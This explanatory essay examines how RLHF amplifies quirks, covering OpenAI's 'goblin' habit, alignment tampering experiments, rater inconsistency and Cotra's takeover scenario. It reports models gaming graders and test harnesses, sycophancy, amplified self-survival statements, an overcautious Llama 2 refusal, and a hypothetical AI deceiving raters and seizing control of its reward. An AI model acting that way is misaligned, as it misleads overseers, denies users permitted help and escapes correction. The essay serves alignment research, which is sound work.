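OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that the company investigated in its own model. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, where a single "little goblin" could be charming, and OpenAI saw no cause for alarm.

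The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. The instructions for this personality, "Nerdy", were to be playful and to undercut pretension through the use of language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times the rate per response in ChatGPT's other answers.

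The Nerdy instructions explained some of this, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that models had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, it tended to give higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

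OpenAI traces the goblins to a reward for playfulness. It doesn't say that human raters liked goblins, or explain how it produced the reward. It may have trained a reward model on people's choices, or asked an AI judge how well each answer fitted a description of the personality. The goblins could be a rater quirk only in the first case, and even then raters might have been choosing the livelier answer regardless of which creature it mentioned.

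The audit also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" or the playful writing around it. OpenAI could test this by replacing each "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again, much as other researchers removed bold text from answers to measure a preference for it. The company has published no such test, and it doesn't say how much higher the answers that mentioned creatures scored.

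### Spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the model also mentioned goblins more often without them. The formula for the best policy does not predict this, because it weights the answers to each prompt by their own scores. A reward for Nerdy answers should therefore not change answers to other prompts, and the KL penalty should discourage any such change.

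But a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others, unless training also teaches the model to treat those settings differently. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Suppose goblins appear in 1 in 100 Nerdy answers and 1 in 10,000 ordinary ones. If both rates quadruple, the ordinary rate is still only 4 in 10,000, which a developer reading samples would probably miss. But because ChatGPT gives 39 ordinary answers for every Nerdy one, many users would still see goblins mentioned.

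The habit could also spread through the training data. Developers often use a model's own answers as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. If the reward favours playful answers and some of them mention goblins, the model mentions goblins more often. Some of those answers then become training examples, so the next round of training starts from a model that already has the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

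OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data containing them. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the problem at once in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress these mentions. It also published a command for users who wanted them back.

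This is better evidence than OpenAI offered about the GPT-4o update, because here the company compared the scores of answers to the same tasks and followed the habit through training. But it doesn't report training the same model without the Nerdy reward. The goblins in GPT-5.5 also don't show how much of the spread came from reused answers, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward was still in use when it trained that model.

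More serious habits can spread through data that has nothing to do with them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines OLMo 3, an open model whose training included 125,000 preference pairs that no rater had judged. Its developers treated an answer from a large model as the winner and an answer from a much smaller one as the loser. OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during the preference stage, and the increase persisted through later reinforcement learning. Training on pairs that a GPT model had judged led to less sycophancy than training on the unjudged pairs.

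### Quirks that accompany better answers

A quirk can become common even if no rater cares about it, as long as the model's better answers contain it more often. Suppose half of a model's answers are good and half are bad, and a certain word appears in 60% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. Raters ignore the word, choose a good answer over a bad one 90% of the time, and choose at random between answers of equal quality. Among pairs where only one answer contains the word, the answer with the word will win two times in three.

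Training can then spread the word in two ways. Even a reward model that measures quality perfectly will raise the word's share from 40% towards 60%, because it favours good answers. A less accurate reward model may treat the word as a sign of quality and reward it in bad answers too, which would raise its share further.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to demonstrate this. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model learned to write either a helpful, safe answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor, harmful answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

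In 41% of the pairs, only the answer GPT-4.1 chose mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. Twenty people who judged 1,000 prompts produced a similar imbalance, at 36% against 1.3%. But when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices learned the opposite preference, scoring the version with "AI" higher in 77% of pairs with similar content.

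Both PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to 100%. Choosing the best of 16 answers, a form of best-of-N sampling, raised it from 20% to 60%. PPO's penalty for diverging from the base policy was tiny, equivalent to a β of 1,000, but DPO reached the same result at a β of 10. The researchers also used best-of-N to amplify sexist claims, recommendations of Tesla and Coca-Cola, and statements in favour of the model's own survival.

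Further experiments separated the two routes:

- Four public reward models that preferred answers without "AI" still made the word more common under best-of-N, because the answers containing it were better.
- Two ordinary models, whose better answers did not mention "AI" more often, picked up the habit from a reward model trained on the biased pairs. The share rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

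The quality gap in the main experiment was extreme, since the answers without "AI" told users to do harmful things. When the researchers made the answers with "AI" only slightly better, best-of-16 still raised their share from 11% to 33%. When both kinds of answer were about equally good, the share didn't rise. In another test, biased pairs amplified the word even though they made up only 5% of an otherwise ordinary preference dataset.

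Alignment tampering requires only that the model writes the answers raters compare, and that the raters record which answer is better without saying why. Despite the name, the model doesn't have to intend anything. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and the quirk, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. The goblins are a plausible example of one that did, with the quirk linked to playfulness instead of quality. "Delve" may be another, if ChatGPT's more polished answers happened to contain it, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the comparisons its raters saw.

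Every repair that Hahm and colleagues tried had a drawback. Repeatedly retraining the reward model on new comparisons from the trained model had greatly slowed the spread of "AI" by the fifth round, but the answers also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to resist misleading features held the share of answers with "AI" to 59% and 67%. With these reward models, the answers beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for a third design that let the word spread to every answer.

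A developer could separate a quirk from quality by rewriting answers so that they differ only in the quirk, but would have to know which quirk to look for. A test that looks for distinct clusters of high-scoring and low-scoring answers can suggest prompts to examine, though 56% of the prompts it flagged were false alarms. For single words, it is easier to start with Juzek and Ward's comparison of a model's vocabulary before and after training. This would catch a sudden increase in mentions of goblins, but it would also flag "radar", so someone still has to review the flagged words.

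## Whose preferences the ratings record

Finding a habit in a model doesn't reveal who wanted it, if anyone did. Suppose again that warm answers win 60 comparisons in 100. Every rater may lean slightly towards warmth. Or 60% of raters may always choose the warm answer while the rest always choose the curt one. Or the raters may have no preference and have picked whichever answer was on the left, where the warm one appeared 60% of the time. The reward model learns the same difference in score in each case, so training amplifies it equally. Hiring different raters could change the result in the second case, and shuffling the answers would change it in the third, but neither would help if all raters share the taste.

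Researchers can't separate these cases using most preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that available datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify raters. Even OpenAI, which knew who its InstructGPT contractors were, usually had only one of them label each comparison.

### The same models ranked by different people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records who gave each rating. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, and they were encouraged to raise personal values and controversial subjects as well as everyday ones. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded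 as a score from 1 to 100.

The researchers ranked the models by how often each outscored the others, using a subset with equal numbers of each type of conversation. The order depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven among those in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa. The order also depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

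Some of this movement is probably chance, since random samples of 100 participants also produced noisy rankings. People in different places also ask different things. But ratings differed between people even when their prompts meant the same thing, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked versions of "Does God exist?"

Kirk and colleagues then simulated a panel choosing one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a representative US sample, took the model that the panel rated highest on average, and checked how the wider population had rated it. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a worse model. Panels of 100 men chose worse models for the population than panels of 100 drawn from the whole sample. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white participants appeared to choose better models for the population as a whole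 but worse ones for non-white participants. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the models shown.

A model's rank combines many features, so these results don't tie any particular quirk to a particular region. Longer answers do look widely popular. They scored higher, as they do in Arena votes, even though the researchers had told the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length would not dominate the ratings. Numbered lists also raised scores, while refusals lowered them. Together, the style features the researchers examined explained only 6% of the variation in scores, and the analysis pooled all participants, so it can't confirm that every group likes longer answers.

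PRISM's participants also spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. When asked beforehand what mattered in a language model, they gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They agreed far less about how important it was for a model to share their values, with scores that averaged 54 and were spread across the scale.

### Values inherited from the pretrained model

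Public opinion surveys are another way to find out whose preferences a model has learned. In 2023, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, compared models' survey answers with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. It confirmed that some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and found that the models represented the views of people over 65 poorly. But a model's opinions may come from its raters or from the text it was trained on before anyone rated its answers.

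In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. A reward model starts as a language model, so it could inherit preferences from that model. The researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words about individual achievement, such as "success", with those of words about relationships, such as "friends".

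The Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and relationship words lower. Relationship words still outnumbered achievement words among the Llama-based models' ten highest-ranked answers. The difference between the two groups reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever.

The same difference appeared in the language models before anyone turned them into reward models. Christian and colleagues showed this partly by running the formula for the best policy backwards, since any two models imply a score that would turn the first into the second:

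score = (1/β) × ln(probability under second model / probability under first model) + a constant

The researchers weighted the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities so that tokens neither model would write didn't dominate. In the scores for turning Gemma into Llama, "Freedom" was above "Love" in all 21 pairs of models they compared.

They trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference pairs and settings to hold the ratings constant. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. In runs with another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap substantially. Reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from the other two after that much data.

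Raters can't have caused a difference between two reward models that learned from the same ratings, though they may be responsible for what the two have in common. Inheritance from the pretrained model is more plausible for values than for layout. Few preference pairs reveal whether love is greater than freedom, so the pretrained model's leanings on such questions survive, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a few hundred pairs to change how much their reward model favoured lists. Inheritance may still explain why that model slightly favoured bold text from the start.

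Developers could check whether a preference comes from the raters by training reward models from several base models on the same pairs. A preference that appears with only one base model is unlikely to come from the raters, but one that appears with all of them could still come from text in all of the base models' training data.

### Ratings without a stable preference

A rating may also record a preference that the rater doesn't hold for long. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and may answer differently months later. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour among raters.

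PRISM reports 44 cases in which a participant scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as showing no real preference. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. In one of these, a participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.

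These cases don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Across PRISM more broadly, they estimated that 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent in the main analysis, but 55% of about 44,000 were in a robustness check with the same thresholds. They matched pairs by the similarity of their prompts, so the larger figure may include different models' answers to the same prompt, which a participant could reasonably score differently. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that slider ratings are noisier than choices between two answers.

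The second dataset came from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that one of the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

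Swings like these matter most when they go in the same direction. Raters who guess can only dilute a preference. If half the raters guess and the other half choose the warm answer 70% of the time, the warm answer is chosen 60% of the time overall. For two of the three pairs of equivalent prompts, the average scores were nearly identical, so individual swings cancelled out. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 80 and 65, and a reward model could learn to treat that difference in wording as a difference in harm.

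### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure to decide which raters to filter out. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

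Each random set had as many prompts as the theme. Suppose a rater scores five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variance of these scores is 800. If random sets of five have an average variance of 1,000, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

The researchers split the raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. To simulate a small rating project, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its score passed 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts.

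That figure shows how much a label can depend on who does the rating, but not that the filtered labels are better. Some other results weaken the case for filtering:

- An appendix says that 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half voted, but 11 also changed when only the less consistent half did. Discarding half the raters at random would be a useful comparison.
- The abstract says that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points. That is the gap between the two halves, so removing one of them would move the overall average by only about half as much.
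- The measure can penalize careful judgment. A rater who separates mild requests about self-harm from dangerous ones will have more varied scores within that theme than one who condemns them all.

Most raters had ratios below 1, so their scores followed the themes to some extent. *PluriHarms* also reports that models tailored to individual raters predicted their scores better than models of the consensus did, which would be hard to explain if the scores were mostly noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings reflect real preferences, and leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that age, politics and other personal traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it when hiring. The developer could measure it cheaply by repeating 5–8% of each rater's items.

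Asking raters the same question again won't reveal that they interpret it differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each may give the same answer every time. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in taste, though clearer instructions might remove it.

### What pooled votes leave out

Pooling ratings can go wrong even when every rater has a stable preference and understands the question. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the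 United States. Their ratings train the chatbot to leave out information that the poorer students badly need.

Suppose answer A omits the grant and answer B explains it. For 70% of raters, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. For the other 30%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. The average benefits are

A: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

B: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3

If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A wins 70% of comparisons and scores higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If the base policy gives each answer half the time, training at β = 5 raises A's share to almost 99%, which lowers the average benefit from 1.85 to about 0.73.

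More votes of this kind wouldn't help. If B were worth only 2 to the minority, its average benefit would be 0.6 and A would be the better choice, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with hidden context do not always contain enough information to rank answers by average benefit.

Researchers have shown that, with more than two answers, the reward model ranks each one by the average chance that a rater prefers it to another answer. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. This method can put an answer that many people mildly like above one that a few people need. That may be sensible when the few are fanatics. Asking raters how strongly they feel would also give them a reason to exaggerate.

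The researchers' method gives each answer a range of possible scores, so that developers can see where raters disagree. They tested it on Anthropic's separate comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores when they used only the helpfulness comparisons and 77% when they used only the harmlessness comparisons, but 53% when they combined the two, so the method detected the hidden difference in instructions.

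They then ranked answers by the low end of each range, which penalizes answers that raters disagree about. An ordinary reward model had scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. One version of the new method reduced this to 13%, but its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. Ranking this way could also suppress the grant information, because raters disagree about that too. The method can show that raters disagree, but it can't show how much the minority cares.

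### How far RLHF can fall short of the best average

Real raters are less predictable than those in the grant example, and their unpredictability provides some information about how strongly they feel. If each rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the values above as scores, those who slightly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B almost never choose A. A's share of the vote falls from 70% to 51%. A still wins because the probability of choosing B levels off as the preference for it grows, so a rater who values B at 10 chooses it hardly more often than one who values it at 5.

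Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average benefit such votes can lose. They define distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the trained policy delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations of users. Benefits run from 0 to 1, and κ describes how sharply users' choices respond to them. (κ is written as β in the paper, but it is separate from optimization pressure.) Dividing the values in the grant example by 10 gives κ = 10, and the best average benefit is 3/0.7, or about 4.3, times that of a policy that always chooses A.

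If each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about κ/2, which is 5 in this case. Without a KL penalty, RLHF's distortion is at most about (κ/2)², or 25. But when the policy has to stay close to its base policy, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with κ.

The proof uses three answers. Nearly all users value answer c at 1, a at 1/κ and b at 0. A tiny minority values b at 1 and the others at 0. Suppose κ is 10 and the minority is one user in 5,000. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b beats c slightly more often than a does (2.5 times in 10,000, against 2.2) because the minority reliably votes for b. If almost every comparison involves c, the reward model scores b above a. Suppose also that the base policy almost never produces c. The penalty keeps c rare, so training shifts the policy from a to b. The average benefit of a is 0.1, which is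 500 times the 0.0002 for b.

This example depends on a mismatch between the comparisons, which c dominates, and the base policy's answers, where c hardly appears. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for a version of RLHF that clips extreme scores. They attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch, not to RLHF itself. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to κ × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency under the base policy. When the frequencies match, distortion grows only in proportion to κ, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. Haghtalab worked on both papers, and the second narrows the first result without contradicting it.

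The reply is reassuring for developers who collect ratings on their own model's current answers, but less so for those who reuse votes on other companies' chatbots, as NVIDIA did with Arena data, because the mismatch may be large. Even a perfect match wouldn't fix the grant example, where the shortfall of 4.3 is within the limit that no method can guarantee to beat. Gölz and colleagues prove that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote, and in the grant example it would also choose A.

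A good average can also leave one group badly served, as the panels of white participants showed. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) therefore proposes guarantees for each group. In the grant example, a chatbot that could tell the groups apart could give A to the 70% and B to the 30%, for an average benefit of 3.7, compared with 3 for giving everyone B. The chatbot might only need to ask whether the student is looking for financial aid.

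## Whether these are failures of outer alignment, and how far they could go

If every group of raters votes for flattery, a chatbot that gives each group exactly what it votes for will flatter all of them. Under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, this is a failure of outer alignment, because the fault lies in the objective rather than in the training. Suppose the objective is rater approval, raters like to hear that they are right, and training works perfectly. The resulting model will flatter people to earn as much approval as possible, although its developers wanted candour.

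The definition of outer alignment compares the objective with the programmers' intentions, not with users' interests. A company that only wanted people to keep coming back would have no outer alignment problem if its chatbot flattered them. OpenAI did have an outer alignment problem when its chatbot flattered users in April 2025, because its published rules already discouraged sycophancy.

The objective can go wrong even when raters aren't vain. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, points out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. For example, a rater may give credit for citations because writers who cite sources have usually checked them. A reward model that copied this rater exactly would reward citations, and the policy could then supply citations without checking the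 sources.

### Where the label is disputed

The label "outer alignment failure" is harder to apply when the reward model makes a mistake that the raters didn't. RLHF trains both a reward model and a policy, each with its own objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* treats a learned reward model as the relevant objective, so any error in it is an outer alignment failure. Someone who regards the raters' judgment as the real objective would say that the reward model failed to learn it.

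Both kinds of error can contribute to the same habit. In the cover-letter example, with raters split 60:40 and β at 5, a reward model that copies the raters exactly increases the share of warm answers from 20% to 65%. If the reward model exaggerates the split to 70:30, the share rises to 95% instead. The raters' taste accounts for the first 45 points and the reward model's error for the other 30, but the policy trains on a single score that combines them.

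| What went wrong | If the objective is the raters' judgment | If the objective is the reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Raters like flattery and the reward model learns this | Outer failure | Outer failure |
| The reward model favours jargon more than raters do | Failure to learn the objective | Outer failure |
| A habit spreads to prompts where nothing rewarded it | Failure of generalization | Failure of generalization |

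Researchers describe the middle case in different ways. Lambert calls over-optimization a measurement problem and says it "isn't a generalization problem." *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that current methods often learn what correlates with human feedback instead of what causes it, which is a failure to generalize. These descriptions are compatible because Lambert's concerns the policy and the survey's concerns the reward model. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a fix. Comparisons that isolate jargon can teach a reward model to stop overrating it, but if raters really like flattery, developers need different raters, instructions or objectives.

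OpenAI's goblins belong in the last row because they appeared in answers that the playfulness reward did not apply to. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives a similar example, in which an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might go to either, because "go to doors" and "go to red objects" both earned full reward in training.

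The goblins are not clearly an inner alignment failure either, because that term covers only optimizers. An optimizer searches through options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without any such search, and a habit of writing "goblin" may likewise involve no goal.

People also disagree about whether RLHF counts as progress on outer alignment. Casper and colleagues say that it can reduce reward hacking relative to hand-written rewards. For instance, people used RLHF to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula. Critics reply that having a person press a reward button is one of the oldest ideas in reinforcement learning, and that it leaves open what the person should press it for. The critics are right that the idea is old, but a reward can still be better than earlier ones if it withstands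 more optimization before the results go wrong. How much it needs to withstand depends on what people ask models to do.

### "Just style"

If quirks only affect how answers look, it hardly matters whether we call them failures of outer alignment. Lambert recalls that around 2023, RLHF had a reputation as "just style transfer". The strongest version of this view is the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, according to which a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and later training only selects a format and tone. If so, a rater quirk could make a chatbot wordier or more gushing, but no less knowledgeable.

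Lambert replies that people value style, which is hard to separate from the information it presents, and that preference training also improves skills. In the open model Tülu 3, the preference stage improved maths, coding and instruction-following, and developers of several other open models report similar gains. But heavy preference training can raise chat scores while weakening maths and coding. Olmo 3's developers released a version of their open model that was stronger in maths, code and reasoning, rather than the versions that did best on chat tests with AI judges.

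This is a fairly convincing defence of RLHF, but it makes rater quirks more worrying, because a method that can improve a model's reasoning can presumably damage it too. And a model's knowledge is of little use to readers who can't tell which of its confident claims are wrong. Cheng and colleagues also found that endorsement made people less willing to apologize, while a friendly tone had no significant effect, so at least one quirk does harm through what the model says rather than how it says it.

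Lambert also blames some of RLHF's bad reputation on how developers used it. Llama 2 Chat once refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, saying it would not help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Anyone who knew what a Linux process was could easily see the mistake. Lambert attributes such refusals to an overly cautious period in AI development and says complaints about them faded quickly.

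### Limits that better engineering may not remove

Casper and colleagues divide RLHF's problems into "tractable" ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and "fundamental" ones, which may be solvable but whose full solution would require a method other than RLHF. They describe the distinction as soft.

Many of the causes behind rater quirks are on the tractable list, including careless raters, biased raters and raters who see only part of what happened. So are biases from the pretrained model. Three of the problems that Casper and colleagues consider fundamental could remain after developers had fixed all of these:

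- People judge difficult work badly even with full information and plenty of time, and a model can earn approval by misleading them.
- A reward model can generalize badly from correct labels, because many different scoring rules fit the same data, even if the data is unlimited.
- A policy can fail even when every reward is correct, by learning to pursue something that merely accompanied the right behaviour in training.

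The last two limits also apply to methods other than RLHF. A developer who replaced raters with a perfect written rubric would avoid the reward model's errors, but the policy could still learn the wrong lesson from correct rewards. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend combining safety measures that fail in different ways. They add that such measures may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems affect the alternatives too.

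Casper and colleagues classify raters' partial views as a tractable problem, which also looks less secure for long tasks. A developer can show raters a second camera angle of a robotic hand, but a coding agent that works for hours may produce more than anyone has time to read. They acknowledge that limited time can have the same effect as missing information. Developers can reduce the problem by sampling the work or using AI assistance, but the result then depends on what the samples and the assistant miss.

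### Cotra on models that learn what raters believe

Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, argues that the gap between approval and truth becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. She imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, using human feedback and some automated rewards. Eventually, many copies of Alex can carry out scientific research on their own. The argument has three assumptions:

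- Companies race to build the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could overpower humanity.
- This kind of training, at a large enough scale, produces such models.
- Companies work hard to make models behave well in everyday use, but take only the most basic precautions against a takeover.

Cotra finds the second assumption plausible. She adopts the other two to see what would happen without special precautions, not because she believes them.

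In Cotra's scenario, Alex comes to understand its own training very well, including the psychology of the people who rate it. When the raters are wrong about something and Alex knows better, an honest answer earns less reward than the answer they believe. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, she suggests, Alex would have earned more reward by hiding or softening any discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. The strategy that earns the most reward is therefore to look as good as possible to the raters and to deceive them when that earns more reward. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

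Hiring more thoughtful raters changes the incentive to game the training but doesn't remove it, because Alex can still benefit from the mistakes those raters make. Honesty can at best do as well as gaming the training, and only if training includes no case in which Alex could see that deception would earn more reward.

Up to this point, Alex resembles an employee who flatters the boss, and Cotra says such behaviour alone would not be an existential threat. The danger comes when many copies of Alex act in the world and people can no longer follow what they do. Alex could then earn more reward by seizing control of the process that assigns it than by pleasing people. If Alex wanted something other than reward, escaping human control would probably help it get that too. Punishing a failed attempt might only teach Alex to wait for a better opportunity.

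Developers can often fix ordinary faults by training larger models on more varied data. Cotra argues that this would make playing the training game worse, because a model that does it is generalizing well. It has learned to maximize reward and continues to do so in a new situation.

### Which premises have evidence

There is good evidence that raters make systematic mistakes. Crowdworkers noticed far fewer errors in assertive answers than the researchers did, and programmers approved more faulty code from a model after it was trained with RLHF.

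Training exploits those mistakes in some cases but not others. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement on only 30–40% of prompts, and Wen and colleagues' models misled evaluators much less when they were rewarded for actual correctness. Since 2022, developers have also shifted much of their training to rewards based on automated checks. Raters then have fewer answers to misjudge, but models still have an incentive to exploit the scoring. Lambert says that models trained this way now exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task. Cotra's scenario included automated rewards from the start, so this shift doesn't refute it.

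Evidence on whether the problem grows with capability is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite one study in which reward hacking became more likely as agents became more capable, and another in which sycophancy sometimes worsened with model size. They also note that sycophancy occurs in models without RLHF and that RLHF's contribution to it is unclear. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger policies began to over-optimize at about the same distance from the starting model as smaller ones did. They held the reward model fixed, but developers can improve the reward model and the raters' tools as policies improve.

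Cotra's argument also depends on the model deceiving knowingly, which is harder to establish from these experiments. Wen and colleagues' programming model, for instance, could learn to write convincing but faulty code without aiming to deceive the evaluator. When Cotra wrote, GPT-3 could say that OpenAI had trained it but could not consistently predict text about its own design. That observation is too old to show what current models know about their training.

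It also matters how often deception is rewarded. Suppose raters are wrong on 1% of prompts, and the false answer they prefer scores one point higher than the truth. A model that always answers truthfully then scores only 0.01 points less on average than one that gives the false answers raters prefer. The best policy under the RLHF objective would still favour those false answers, because it weights the answers to each prompt separately. But real training might not find that policy, or might produce a model that repeats a few popular errors without learning a general strategy of deceiving raters.

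Some researchers suggested to Cotra that honesty might be an especially simple or natural strategy for a model to learn. She answers that it would be risky to rely on training being powerful enough to produce a model like Alex but too weak to find the strategy that earns more reward than honesty. Her answer is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show which strategy training would find.

The final step, from gaming raters to taking over, is the hardest to test, because nobody can safely give a model a real opportunity to take over. Cotra expects the evidence to remain ambiguous, because if researchers train out each fault they find and eventually stop finding new ones, the model may have become safe or may have learned what they look for. She also says she isn't confident in her conclusion, even under her own assumptions.

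### Whether a trained model aims at reward

Alex plans to obtain reward, at least in the main version of Cotra's story. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* rejects the common expectation that very capable trained models will do this. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets lots of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A reward optimizer trained to eat pizza, for example, would choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. On his account, reward only strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. A model rewarded for flattery becomes more inclined to flatter, but it need not pursue reward or have any concept of a rater.

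Turner therefore rejects the usual way of thinking about outer alignment. He advises researchers to study how training shapes a model's thinking rather than look for objectives that would be safe to maximize, because he doesn't expect trained models to maximize them.

A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a model's behaviour directly without building a separate model of its environment. These include PPO, so the argument still covers standard RLHF. The pseudonymous writer gwern disputes how widely the argument applies, and argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites gwern and asks for proofs or experiments that could settle the matter.

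Reward hacking alone can't show whether a model seeks reward, because a model that cheats on a test may be pursuing the score or repeating a trick that training reinforced. The spread of goblins fits Turner's account better, since a model that sought reward would have had no reason to mention them where the reward didn't apply. But one verbal habit is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it plans a long task.

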